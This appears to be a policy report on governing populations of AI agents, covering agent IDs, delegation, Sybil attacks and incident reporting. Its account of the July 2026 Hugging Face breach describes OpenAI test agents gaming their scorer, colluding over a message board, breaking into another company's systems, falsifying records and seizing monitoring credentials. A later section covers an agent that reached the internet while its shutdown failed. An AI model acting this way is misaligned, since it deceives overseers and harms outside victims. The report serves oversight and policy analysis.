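Ruan's method comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members, and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, which gives 16 cells, and compares five frameworks with them. The five are NIST's agent initiative, the Berkeley profile, Singapore's framework, the EU AI Act, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI; the OWASP list is not included.

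He finds that the five concentrate on controlling the quality of AI systems' output and on carrying out decisions. All of them omit two cells, which he calls "investment-capitalization" and "kinship and socialization". They also lack any way to connect the different functions. An organisation that followed all five would therefore still lack what he considers a complete system of governance.

Part of this criticism depends on Parsons's theory. Omitting kinship and socialisation leaves a gap only if a population of agents needs something like a family or a school. A human society has to teach its values to children, but an agent gets most of its tendencies from training and instructions. Developers' safety policies already cover some of this training and instruction, so a framework for companies that use agents could reasonably leave them out.

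Ruan divides the scheme's 16 cells into 64 functions and estimates that the OpenClaw population has at most 19 percent of them in place, or about 12, with a range of 17 to 30 percent under different assumptions. He counts each function as present or absent and gives them equal weight, so a court would count as much as an educational body. A different list of functions would give a different percentage, so the figure is a poor measure of how dangerous the situation is.

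The rest of the criticism does not depend on the scheme. Applying the checklist in this report's first section exposes a similar gap, although the checklist came from a list of failures and a policy workshop, not a theory of society. Singapore's framework helps a company control its own agents, but it does not provide a way to decide whether their joint effect on prices is acceptable. The point about missing connections also holds. An ID system, a marketplace and a dispute service can each work well, but a cheated buyer gets no help unless the marketplace accepts the ID as evidence and acts on the service's decision.

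Timing slightly weakens the comparison. Ruan wrote in April 2026, when NIST's initiative was only a few months old and NIST had mostly asked for comments. Singapore's May revision added the passage on collusion and updated its discussion of protocols for agents that buy and sell. The revision treats agents more clearly as economic actors, but it doesn't limit how they may behave in a market, so this part of his criticism still applies.

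Ruan also considers the objection that some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around. He replies that his scheme describes what a society of agents needs and does not predict that agents will comply, and he wants penalties and technical enforcement for those that don't. The reply is fair, but it leaves the hardest part unsolved, which is who has the authority to enforce the rules in an open environment.

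### The frameworks against the checklist

A developer's safety policy applies only to that developer, and the published guidance is advisory unless a law or contract adopts it. The table therefore marks each job as advised or absent in Singapore's framework, which is the most relevant of these documents to groups of agents, and lists related efforts beside it.

| Job | Singapore's framework | Related efforts |
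|---|---|---|
| Identify | Advised: a unique, verifiable identity for each of a company's agents | Five Eyes agencies advise strong identity management; NIST is studying agent identity |
| Evaluate | Advised for a company's own agents, separately and together; absent for joint tests with counterparties | Frontier developers test their own models before release |
| Monitor | Advised: logs, alerts and halts within the company's system | Five Eyes agencies advise continuous monitoring |
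| Report | Advised within the company and for its users; absent between companies that trade | Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers share intelligence about threats |
| Incentivise | Advised: contracts that divide obligations between a company and its vendors | Pillsbury expects NIST's standards to influence procurement |
| Rules for markets | Absent, although IMDA names collusion as a risk | Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with economists and platforms to understand wider effects |
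| Cross-border reach | Absent | Five Eyes agencies issued joint advice, but it binds nobody |
| Lasting human influence | Advised: training that keeps staff able to do the work themselves; absent for wider effects on society | Five Eyes agencies advise human oversight |

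## Identifying agents and the people behind them

Singapore's framework advises companies to give each agent a verifiable identity, but this helps the supplier only if it can check the identity of agents it hasn't dealt with before. If the manufacturer disowns an order placed by the purchasing agent, the supplier needs to know which agent placed it and for whom before it can block the agent, warn other sellers or demand payment. A market regulator has the same problem on a larger scale, because it can't tell whether fifty buying agents represent fifty companies or one.

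Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors developed the idea of agent IDs in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) then set out what an ID should contain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) described the supporting systems that IDs would need, such as certification and ways to tie an agent to a legal person.

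### What an ID records and who issues it

Chan and colleagues define an ID as an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is unique to one running copy of a system, as a tail number is to one aircraft. Copies need separate identifiers because their instructions differ and an attacker may hijack one of them. The attributes can be any other useful information. The researchers suggest starting with the developer's description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

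Linking an agent to its principal, the person or company behind it, is a separate step from identifying the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this step identity binding. Someone first checks who the person or company is, then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. Similarly, other drivers see only the number on a car's licence plate, while a registry holds the owner's name.

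The simplest option is for the company that runs an agent to issue its credentials. This works well inside one organisation, but a stranger would have to take the company's word for it. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes using outside issuers. A registration authority would check the legal entity behind an agent, and a certificate authority would then issue a digital certificate. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents do business through legal entities listed in a national registry. The registry would record who owns each entity and the keys needed to check its agents' credentials.

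A registry listing proves little unless someone checks the entries. Reid and colleagues report that agents in the AI Village have listed themselves on public agent registries. They also cite research by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents can find and use through public servers. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. An agent that picks another agent or a tool from such listings may be relying on something that no person has reviewed.

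### How another agent checks an ID

Anyone can copy an ID, so an agent must also prove that the ID is its own. In the usual method, the purchasing agent holds a private key and a registry publishes the matching public key. The sales agent sends a fresh random number, the purchasing agent signs it with the private key, and the sales agent uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor who has copied the ID but lacks the private key will fail the check. Such checks take milliseconds, according to *How to Count AIs*.

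Chan and colleagues consider three ways to cheat with an agent's ID. Someone could alter the ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption guards against, or forge one in an issuer's name, which the issuer's digital signature guards against. Someone could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires binding the ID to the agent's actual messages, and existing standards for tracing the origin of images and text offer a model for doing so.

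These methods fail if someone steals the private key or if people bypass the system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on public comments, warns that many users share their own passwords with agents. The service then cannot tell that an agent is acting instead of the user. The post adds that companies often leave long-lived keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

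A successful check also shows only who vouches for the agent, and whoever vouches may be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy practices without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An agent ID from a lax issuer could similarly make a dishonest seller look respectable.

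### Passing authority to an unknown agent

An ID shows who an agent is, but the supplier and the bank also need to know what it may do. Most current systems rely for this on OAuth, a standard that lets one app use an account on another service. The user signs in and approves the request, and the service gives the app a token, a string of characters that grants limited access without revealing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect so that people can give agents limited authority.

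An ordinary OAuth token works for only one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that such a token can't link an agent's dealings with several counterparties or, when an agent delegates part of its job, connect the sub-agent to the agent that created it.

Suppose the bank's payment agent may pay the supplier up to $8,000 for this order by Friday. The supplier is abroad, so the payment agent wants to confirm that the account on the invoice really belongs to it. In a public registry it finds an account-checking agent that the bank has never used. A careful handover would go as follows:

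1. The payment agent asks for the checking agent's ID and makes it sign a random number. If the ID names no principal, the bank's rules should end the process here.
2. The bank's authorisation system creates a new, narrower token. It lets the checking agent read the name and account number on one invoice, expires after ten minutes, and gives no right to pay anyone or to pass the task on.
3. The token records the chain of authority, from the manufacturer to the payment agent to the checking agent, along with the purpose.
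4. The checking agent presents the token to the bank's invoice service, which checks the signature, the time limit and the permissions before releasing the two details.
5. The checking agent reports its result, and its access lapses.

Narrowing the token stops a dishonest checking agent from paying itself, but the agent can still falsely confirm a fraudster's account. The payment agent would then send the $8,000 without exceeding its own authority. To catch this, the bank would need a second source or a human approval. The bank also can't take back the details that the checking agent has read.

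A standard may not require the chain in step 3. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, has fields for the most recent delegator, the full chain, the purpose and the limits, but only the first is compulsory. A minimal token would therefore identify the payment agent but not the manufacturer, and an investigator would have to ask the bank for the rest of the chain. NIST mentions another specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry authority along a chain and reduce it at each handover.

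Chan and colleagues note that a user could also deliberately avoid leaving a recorded link between two agents by copying the old agent's inputs into the new one by hand. To catch this, a deployer would have to compare its users' conversations, an intrusion that Chan and colleagues think may be acceptable only when the stakes are high.

### Cancelling an ID or a permission

Inside one company, an administrator can cancel an agent's access in a central system, and every service that checks the system will refuse the agent. This works only if services check it at the right time. The purchasing agent that overspent after its limit changed had checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation.

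Credentials are harder to cancel when strangers verify them without a central provider. Reid and colleagues explain that the issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. A thief could use a stolen one-day credential for up to a day. A ten-minute credential reduces this risk but needs 144 renewals a day per agent, or 144,000 for a company with a thousand agents. This approach is poorly suited to agents that run for months.

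Cancelling the purchasing agent's authority should also stop any agent working under it. A service can enforce this only if it checks every link in the chain of delegation, which it can't do when the token shows only the last link. Cancellation doesn't undo actions the agents have already completed.

### What exists in December 2026

Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) handle much of the traffic between agents and the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes OAuth as MCP's main way to authorise access. In A2A, an agent's operator publishes a file called a card at a standard address on its website. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry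 Solutions* (2025) lists the common contents of such files as the agent's name, its address for messages and its basic capabilities. The card tells a purchasing agent where to find a sales agent and what it can do, but doesn't by itself show that any company is accountable for the sales agent.

Booth and colleagues ask in their concept paper how companies should identify agents, manage their keys, limit their authority and link their actions to a person. They restrict the first project to agents inside enterprises and expressly exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Starting with internal agents is sensible because companies can control them, but it leaves out the account-checking agent and, depending on how well the manufacturer knows the supplier, perhaps the sales agent.

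The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a conference session held in November. The demonstration project was still only planned. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) runs the work, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and still invites comments. NIST acknowledges that agents acting for consumers are harder to identify, and says the FIDO standards body's work on tying agents to users is at an early stage.

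Payment networks have moved faster. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched services similar to Mastercard's Agent Pay over the same period. A network can identify agents' purchases because it already sets rules for its members and each card is linked to an account holder. However, these schemes don't cover the bargaining that leads to a payment.

Legal duties do little to help identify agents. The disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act protect people, not other agents. The Act also requires providers to register the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls a first step towards registering agents. But that duty doesn't apply yet, and it covers the product rather than each running copy, so the supplier still wouldn't know which copy placed an order or for whom.

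*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on what developers disclose. It is based on public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Supports A2A | 6, all of them business platforms |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable browser label and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
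| Uses a browser label like Chrome's and ordinary-looking network addresses | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The figures measure documentation. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products' behaviour, so some agents may disclose more in practice. Only 23 percent of the companies responded in any form before publication, and some products will have changed during 2026. Even so, a website that verified visiting agents by their signatures could have recognised only one of these 30.

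Companies may have a reason to keep their agents hard to recognise, because a website can block an agent that identifies itself. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser agent did not identify itself. Perplexity justifies ignoring websites' instructions to automated visitors by arguing that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. That may be fair to the user, but the website cannot verify whom the agent serves.

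### One party posing as many

A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, can be used on any system that treats the number of participants as evidence, such as a vote or a review score. Suppose an honest supplier of bearings has 40 good reviews from 40 customers. A dishonest rival could register 200 agents that praise one another, and a purchasing agent that only counts reviews would prefer the rival.

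Agents make it easier to commit fraud with many fake accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating many fake accounts to play them. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. That would be roughly 88 agents per person, though Ruan counted only about half as many registered agents. The ratio shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people involved. It doesn't prove that anyone was cheating, since one person may run many agents for good reasons.

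Reid and colleagues suggest three defences. Proof of personhood gives each human at most one root credential, usually based on official documents or a phone number. Principal binding ties every agent to the person or organisation it acts for, so a marketplace can count 200 reviews from one company's agents as one. Statistical detection flags accounts that behave too much alike, a method online shops already use to find fake reviews.

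Principal binding suits the bearings market best because most participants are companies. A company can still run as many agents as it likes, but they don't count as independent of one another. A seller could set up several shell companies, which costs more than creating agents but may be worthwhile for a large contract. The marketplace would then have to check who owns the companies. Statistical detection could help, but it might also flag honest firms that use the same agent product.

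Even with reliable identities, reputation scores could be biased when language models summarise what agents report about one another, because the models tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use by August 2026 that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected this bias.

### Agents that refuse to carry IDs

A voluntary ID scheme may identify mainly honest users, because fraudsters have the least reason to carry an accurate ID. People can also lend an ID to someone else, or use a verified agent to buy goods for an unverified one.

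Ship tracking suggests that an identification system can be useful even if some people evade it. International rules require most large ships on international voyages to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. Some crews switch it off or broadcast a false identity, but a ship that isn't transmitting attracts suspicion and still needs a port that will let it in. Banks, marketplaces and payment networks could similarly refuse agents without IDs or limit what they may do.

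The comparison between ships and agents fails in three ways. A ship that stops broadcasting its identity still appears on radar and in satellite images, whereas an agent without an ID can look like a person using a browser. Anyone can start a new copy of an agent in seconds, far faster than a shipowner could replace a blacklisted vessel. Finally, a ship is normally registered with a state that has legal authority over it, but Reid and colleagues find no authority that can issue identities to all agents in an open environment.

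The comparison therefore supports IDs more strongly at points an agent can't avoid, such as a bank transfer, than across the whole web. Chan and colleagues would similarly concentrate requirements on large financial transactions and on services that let agents contact people, while still giving agents without IDs limited access elsewhere. Incentives could widen coverage. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by Werbach to give legal protections to deployers who register an agent's function, data access and degree of autonomy.

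### Surveillance and the advantage of large firms

An ID can expose its user even if it names nobody. Services that see the same ID repeatedly can combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. A rival that learned what the manufacturer's agent was buying might work out the manufacturer's production plans. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an agent, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that the loss of anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

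An agent could prove that a verified company stands behind it without naming the company. A trusted intermediary would hold the name and release it only under set conditions, and internet providers already do something similar in criminal investigations. This arrangement moves the privacy risk to the intermediary, which would become an attractive target for hackers and governments. Nobody has yet settled who may ask the intermediary for names.

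Using a new ID for each task would make tracking harder, and Booth and colleagues ask whether identity information should be temporary or fixed. But an agent that keeps changing IDs can't build a reputation, and can escape a bad one. An intermediary that privately knew which IDs belonged to the same principal could solve this, but it would hold even more information. This loss of privacy seems acceptable for a bank transfer of several thousand dollars, but is much harder to justify for an agent that only reads public web pages.

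IDs could also strengthen large firms. A big platform can issue credentials to the agents it runs, but has little reason to issue them to anyone else's. If banks and marketplaces required IDs, people who run their own agents might have to move to a large provider or lose access. According to Reid and colleagues, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, also warns of vendor lock-in. To get its agent's credentials accepted, a supplier might then have to buy the agent from the same vendor as its customers.

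Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a model, as do Reid and colleagues. This free service automated the certificates that secure websites, which removed most of the cost for small operators. But Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. A similar free service could give every agent a stable identifier and a key, which would be enough to recognise the same agent on its next visit. Linking that agent to an accountable principal would need public funding or fees, because confirming that a real company stands behind it means checking documents, sometimes in another country. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has taken on the job of making that link.

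## Detecting, reporting and stopping failures that spread between systems

A verified ID is useful only once someone knows something has gone wrong. Suppose a fraudster sends false invoices to many manufacturers, and their banks' payment agents begin paying the invoices. Somebody has to notice the pattern, decide it is an incident and not a few ordinary mistakes, tell the people who can act, stop further payments, and find out how the fraud worked. These steps may fall to several organisations, and none of them has to make sure the next step happens.

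The pattern is hard to notice because each organisation sees so little of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 manufacturers each dispute one invoice a month on average, and that one month they each dispute two. A manufacturer would have two or more disputes about one month in four by chance alone, so none of them has much reason to worry. But anyone who could see all the records would count 400 disputes instead of the usual 200. If disputes are normally independent, the total rarely differs from its average by more than about 30, so chance could not plausibly explain the rise.

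Population-level monitoring means watching many agents' combined behaviour for patterns like this one. A marketplace or payment network could do it for its own customers, but none of the laws and standards described so far makes anyone responsible for doing it across a whole economy.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work without contact with the others or open access to the internet.

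OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account of what the agents did, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, they used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

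Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

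The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, and some, to get results that would help the rest, ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. This is some of the best evidence so far that a group can have capabilities its members lack.

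### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come mostly from its own report.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the security test and a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
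| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, told its developer about the flaw and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder in its systems | It cut off the intruder's access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
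| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found that it matched | OpenAI blocked the test completely, and told the public the next day |
| 25 July | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the model most responsible |

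The early failures were mostly in recognising that there was an incident. Staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw the message board again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Repairs on 5 and 6 July fixed the flaw that agents had used, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July and built a new message board that day.

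Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI took about 55 days from the first sign in May to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the breach.

Working alone, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have linked the breach at Hugging Face to an OpenAI model. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had already reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI knew about its tests but not about the victim. The companies made the link when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed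 that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach.

Agent IDs might not have shortened the search by much, since the agents got in with other people's credentials. A routine way for a victim and a developer to compare evidence would probably have helped more.

### One company's agents and many companies' agents

OpenAI ran every agent in the incident, so for most of its course the failure occurred under a single organization's governance. The incident therefore provides limited evidence about agents with different owners.

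First, the conditions favoured cooperation. The agents ran on two models from one developer, shared a service, and faced the same kind of scoring. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced the habit of collaborating through improvised channels, even when the agents had not been given a tool for collaborating. Agents that represent a buyer and a seller have less reason to help each other, so the rate at which these agents joined in is weak evidence of how often agents from different companies would.

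Second, the response was easier because OpenAI owned all of the agents, so it could switch them off and collect their records in one place. Even so, it reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything involving the model family, then found another copy still running on 29 July. If the agents had belonged to the manufacturer, the supplier and the bank, each company could have stopped only its own.

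The incident shows more about the problems outsiders face. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about the test and could not inspect the agents. Anyone who meets a stranger's agent in an open environment is in the same position. Hugging Face had to detect the attack, contain it and warn the public before the agents' owner knew anything had happened.

It also shows how failures persist. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The false contact list in the AI Village had also spread through a file, though it did little damage. OpenAI reports that, in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of OpenAI's agents similarly reused access that another laboratory's agent had left exposed.

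### What Article 73 requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority once the provider has found a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has 15 days from learning of the incident in most cases, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities.

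The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission drafted guidelines on how to apply this duty. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz objected in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft treated each incident as a single occurrence caused by one system. They wanted the guidelines to state that harm can arise from interaction between systems and build up over many events. They also noted that the draft gave users, researchers, campaign groups and whistleblowers no structured way to report.

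Their objection about a single system is only partly right about the Act. The definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and there can be a "reasonable likelihood" of a link even if the system is not the only cause. If two high-risk systems contributed to the same death, both providers might have to report it.

In practice, however, the authority may still receive reports from only some of the providers involved. If the applicants' agents in the earlier loan example misled the bank's credit agent into rejecting people from one ethnic group, the credit agent's provider would have to report that. The providers of the applicants' agents would not, because their products are probably not high-risk. If several systems each contributed a little, each provider might also decide that its own system's share was too small to count as a likely cause. Guidelines could fix this last problem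 by instructing providers to consider the systems' joint effect.

The objection about single occurrences is stronger. A 15-day deadline suits an event with a date, such as a power cut, but when a harm grows over two years, there may be no clear day on which the provider learned of it. The Act also has no rule for adding up small harms, so 10,000 slightly unfair decisions might never count as one incident.

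For some of the article's examples, though, the main limit is the range of systems that Article 73 covers. The article mentions pricing software in Germany's fuel market and a Russian network that planted propaganda for AI models to repeat. Neither clearly involves a high-risk system, so better wording on interactions would not have made them reportable. In the propaganda case, several models also drew on the same bad source rather than affecting one another.

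The article objects to the draft guidelines, so it cannot establish what a later version requires. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to bind companies from August 2026, but guidelines can only explain the Act, not extend it to new kinds of system. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the high-risk classification itself has also been postponed to December 2027. Until then, Article 73 will have little practical effect.

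### Whether OpenAI had to report

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty is more relevant than Article 73 to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were not a high-risk product.

OpenAI filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

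The facts could support either view. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, though the version in the test had fewer safeguards. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did most of the damage. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so OpenAI might not have had to report an attack by the prototype alone. That would be a serious gap, because developers test their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them.

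Telling victims promptly may matter as much as reporting to regulators. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. According to the Romanian news report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (Mediafax), OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and told the government 30 days after that. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. The second delay is harder to excuse than the first because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

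### Near misses and slow harm in American states

As enacted, California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. California also requires a channel for the public to report incidents, one of the things Fernández Ashman and colleagues found missing from the European draft.

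SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone dies or suffers injury because of unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works;
- someone dies or suffers injury because the developer loses control of a model;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm.

The fourth is the closest these laws come to a near-miss rule, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

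The Hugging Face incident shows how uncertain this rule could be. It caused no injury, so the first two categories do not apply. Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. But the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people, so a developer could argue that the agents had not tried to deceive the developer. A prosecutor could reply that investigators rely on the same records.

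Cumulative harm mostly falls outside both the California and EU laws. In California, this is because a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident. The EU's definition also requires some harm to have occurred, so it excludes near misses.

Under a broad duty to report near misses, a regulator might receive so many separate reports that it overlooked the few that mattered. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable limits. Regular totals by type of behaviour, with full reports only for serious cases or sudden increases, would be easier to use. Totals would also reveal slow trends that are hard to see in individual reports, but only if companies counted in the same way.

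### Why human reviewers fall behind

The message board shows how quickly reviewers can fall behind. Agents posted about 14,000 messages and files a day. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take around 15 people working eight-hour days, not counting the agents' far longer records of their own work. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages.

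Wijk and colleagues faced the same difficulty after the event. They had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few regulators and almost no manufacturers could investigate on that scale.

Groups of agents are hard to monitor, as well as to test, because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each added agent. For example, 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs. A reviewer who follows one agent closely can miss a pattern that is obvious only from the messages between several agents.

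OpenAI's main response has been to have AI systems do the first review of models' written reasoning and actions. These systems look for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, then alert staff. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

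Pausing by default is a sensible change, because on 27 June the default was to continue. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system against an incident it already understood.

Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can check. In an invented example, a monitor checks a million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. If it catches all 10 and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a thousand, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1 alert in 100 is real. At 30 minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 60 people working full days. A company without that many reviewers would have to ignore some alerts, make the monitor less sensitive, or let software act on alerts without human review.

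### What automatic containment offers

Automatic containment means software slows, isolates or stops an agent without waiting for a person, much as a stock exchange halts trading after a sudden fall in prices. It is attractive because it can act as fast as the agents do. Since the incident, OpenAI has said that safeguards need to work at that speed.

Companies can contain a failure without switching everything off. A bank could hold payments to accounts it has never paid before, while letting regular payments through. A marketplace could limit how many orders its agents place in a minute, or isolate agents that have read a suspicious catalogue. These measures cause less disruption than a full shutdown when an alarm turns out to be false, so companies can use them earlier.

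A false alarm can cause damage beyond the company that raised it. If the payment agent stops, the supplier may hold back its shipment and the manufacturer may have to halt production. The supplier's monitoring might then flag the missing payment and stop more agents. A safety shutdown can spread disruption along the same links as a real failure, and companies that have tested their shutdowns separately may not discover this until it happens.

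Automatic safeguards can also hinder people responding to an attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse its attackers' activity, but the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a freely available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company's systems. A victim without such a fallback would have lost time during the attack.

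The containment system can also fail or come under attack. An attacker who can imitate a danger signal could shut down a competitor's agents. The monitoring system is another target. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. A shutdown system shared by a whole market would protect more people than separate ones, but a single fault in it could stop the market or leave it unprotected.

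### The failed shutdown of 20 September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI strengthened its controls, an agent in an offline training exercise found a way to contact a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot a simple test question and then 18 requests for help with its task. A monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not trigger, and the agent kept running for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand.

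In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI confirms the breach, the halted training run and a wider pause. It says its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The quoted passage does not mention the shutdown failure, which comes from press accounts of the company's report. NDTV Profit, Fladgate and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) all report that the shutdown failed. Accounts differ on whether the two and a half hours began with the breach or the alert, but the difference matters little.

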